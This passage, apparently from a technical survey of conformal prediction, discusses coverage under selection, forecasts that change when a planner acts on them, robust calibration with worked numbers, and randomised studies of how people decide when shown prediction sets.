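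Coverage among the selected cases is harder to guarantee when the selection depends on the other cases, as when choosing the top tenth of shops, or on the region itself. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe an extension of full conformal prediction that is designed to maintain this coverage by computing a new cut-off for each candidate value. Kiyani and colleagues leave a separate guarantee for each action to future work.

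The α bound on collisions applies to all runs together, so if the planner finds an allowed route in only half of them, the collision rate in those runs could be as high as 2α.

### When acting changes the forecast

Lindemann and colleagues assume that the car's movements don't change how pedestrians walk. They argue that this is roughly true for a car that drives cautiously, and admit that it fails when a robot gets too close to someone. In that case, the calibration paths come from people who weren't reacting to the robot.

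One suggestion is robust conformal prediction, which makes the region large enough for every distribution within a chosen distance of the original one. A simple version measures the distance by the largest change ε in the probability of any event. The miss rate after the change is at most the old miss rate plus ε, so a user who needs a miss rate of α can calibrate at α − ε. For the vehicle, with α = 1/51 and ε = 0.01, the minimum number of calibration paths rises from 50 to 104. If ε is 2% or more, the method gives no finite region. The user also has to guess ε, since the calibration data contain no information about how people will react.

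A planner can also forecast the pedestrians and plan the route together, so that the forecast includes their reactions. Lindemann and colleagues wrote in 2023 that existing methods of this kind gave no measurable safety guarantees. Adaptive conformal inference keeps its long-run miss rate even if outcomes respond to the intervals, because its bound holds for any sequence. But a long-run average is of little use in driving, because the method adjusts in response to misses, and a miss may be a collision.

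Reactions to a forecast can also make it look better than it is. If a shop bakes only as many loaves as the upper limit of its interval, its recorded sales can never exceed that limit, even when demand does. The shop would have to record when it sold out, or estimate the lost sales, to find out whether the interval covers demand.

### How people decide with prediction sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a pre-registered randomised trial with 450 people. Each person did one of three tasks: naming objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, or sorting names from Wikipedia into types such as athlete or company. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw conformal sets. The researchers set the conformal level so that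 the sets' coverage would match that of the three-label lists. The conformal sets were smaller, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 labels, and their size showed how uncertain the model was.

People given conformal sets were more accurate than people given three-label lists on all three tasks (p = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0008), by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations of individual accuracy. They were more accurate than people given no help by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations. The sets didn't consistently make people faster.

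In a follow-up on the emotion task, the researchers kept the same coverage target but raised the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77 labels, and people's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. This fits the idea that smaller sets help people, but the difference is only about 1.2 standard errors. People with sets also did worse than the model alone, whose best guess was right 67.2% of the time.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, found a less favourable result with a harder task. They asked 600 people to label 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 labels. Participants saw no prediction, the model's top label, its top ten labels or a conformal set. On ordinary images, people with conformal sets were no more accurate than those with the top label or top ten, and sometimes less. On images distorted by effects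 such as blur or snow, the sets helped. For the hard distorted images, the top-ten lists contained the right label for 60% of the images with smaller conformal sets and 20% of those with larger ones. The conformal sets contained it for 90% of the images in both groups, but averaged 30 labels in the first group and 91 in the second.

Two other studies looked at whether people should be free to ignore the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people and found that people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set. But when the set omits the right label, this restriction forces a wrong answer even from people who would have chosen correctly on their own. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems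 Based on Prediction Sets*, developed a way to keep the rate of such cases below a limit the user chooses, and found that reducing this harm came with lower accuracy.

All four studies are about labels, so their results may not carry over to forecasts. Cresswell and colleagues name time series as a subject for future research. Someone with a set of three labels has to pick one of them, while a baker with an interval from 167 to 253 loaves has to decide how many to bake, based on the interval and the cost of a wasted loaf and a lost customer.
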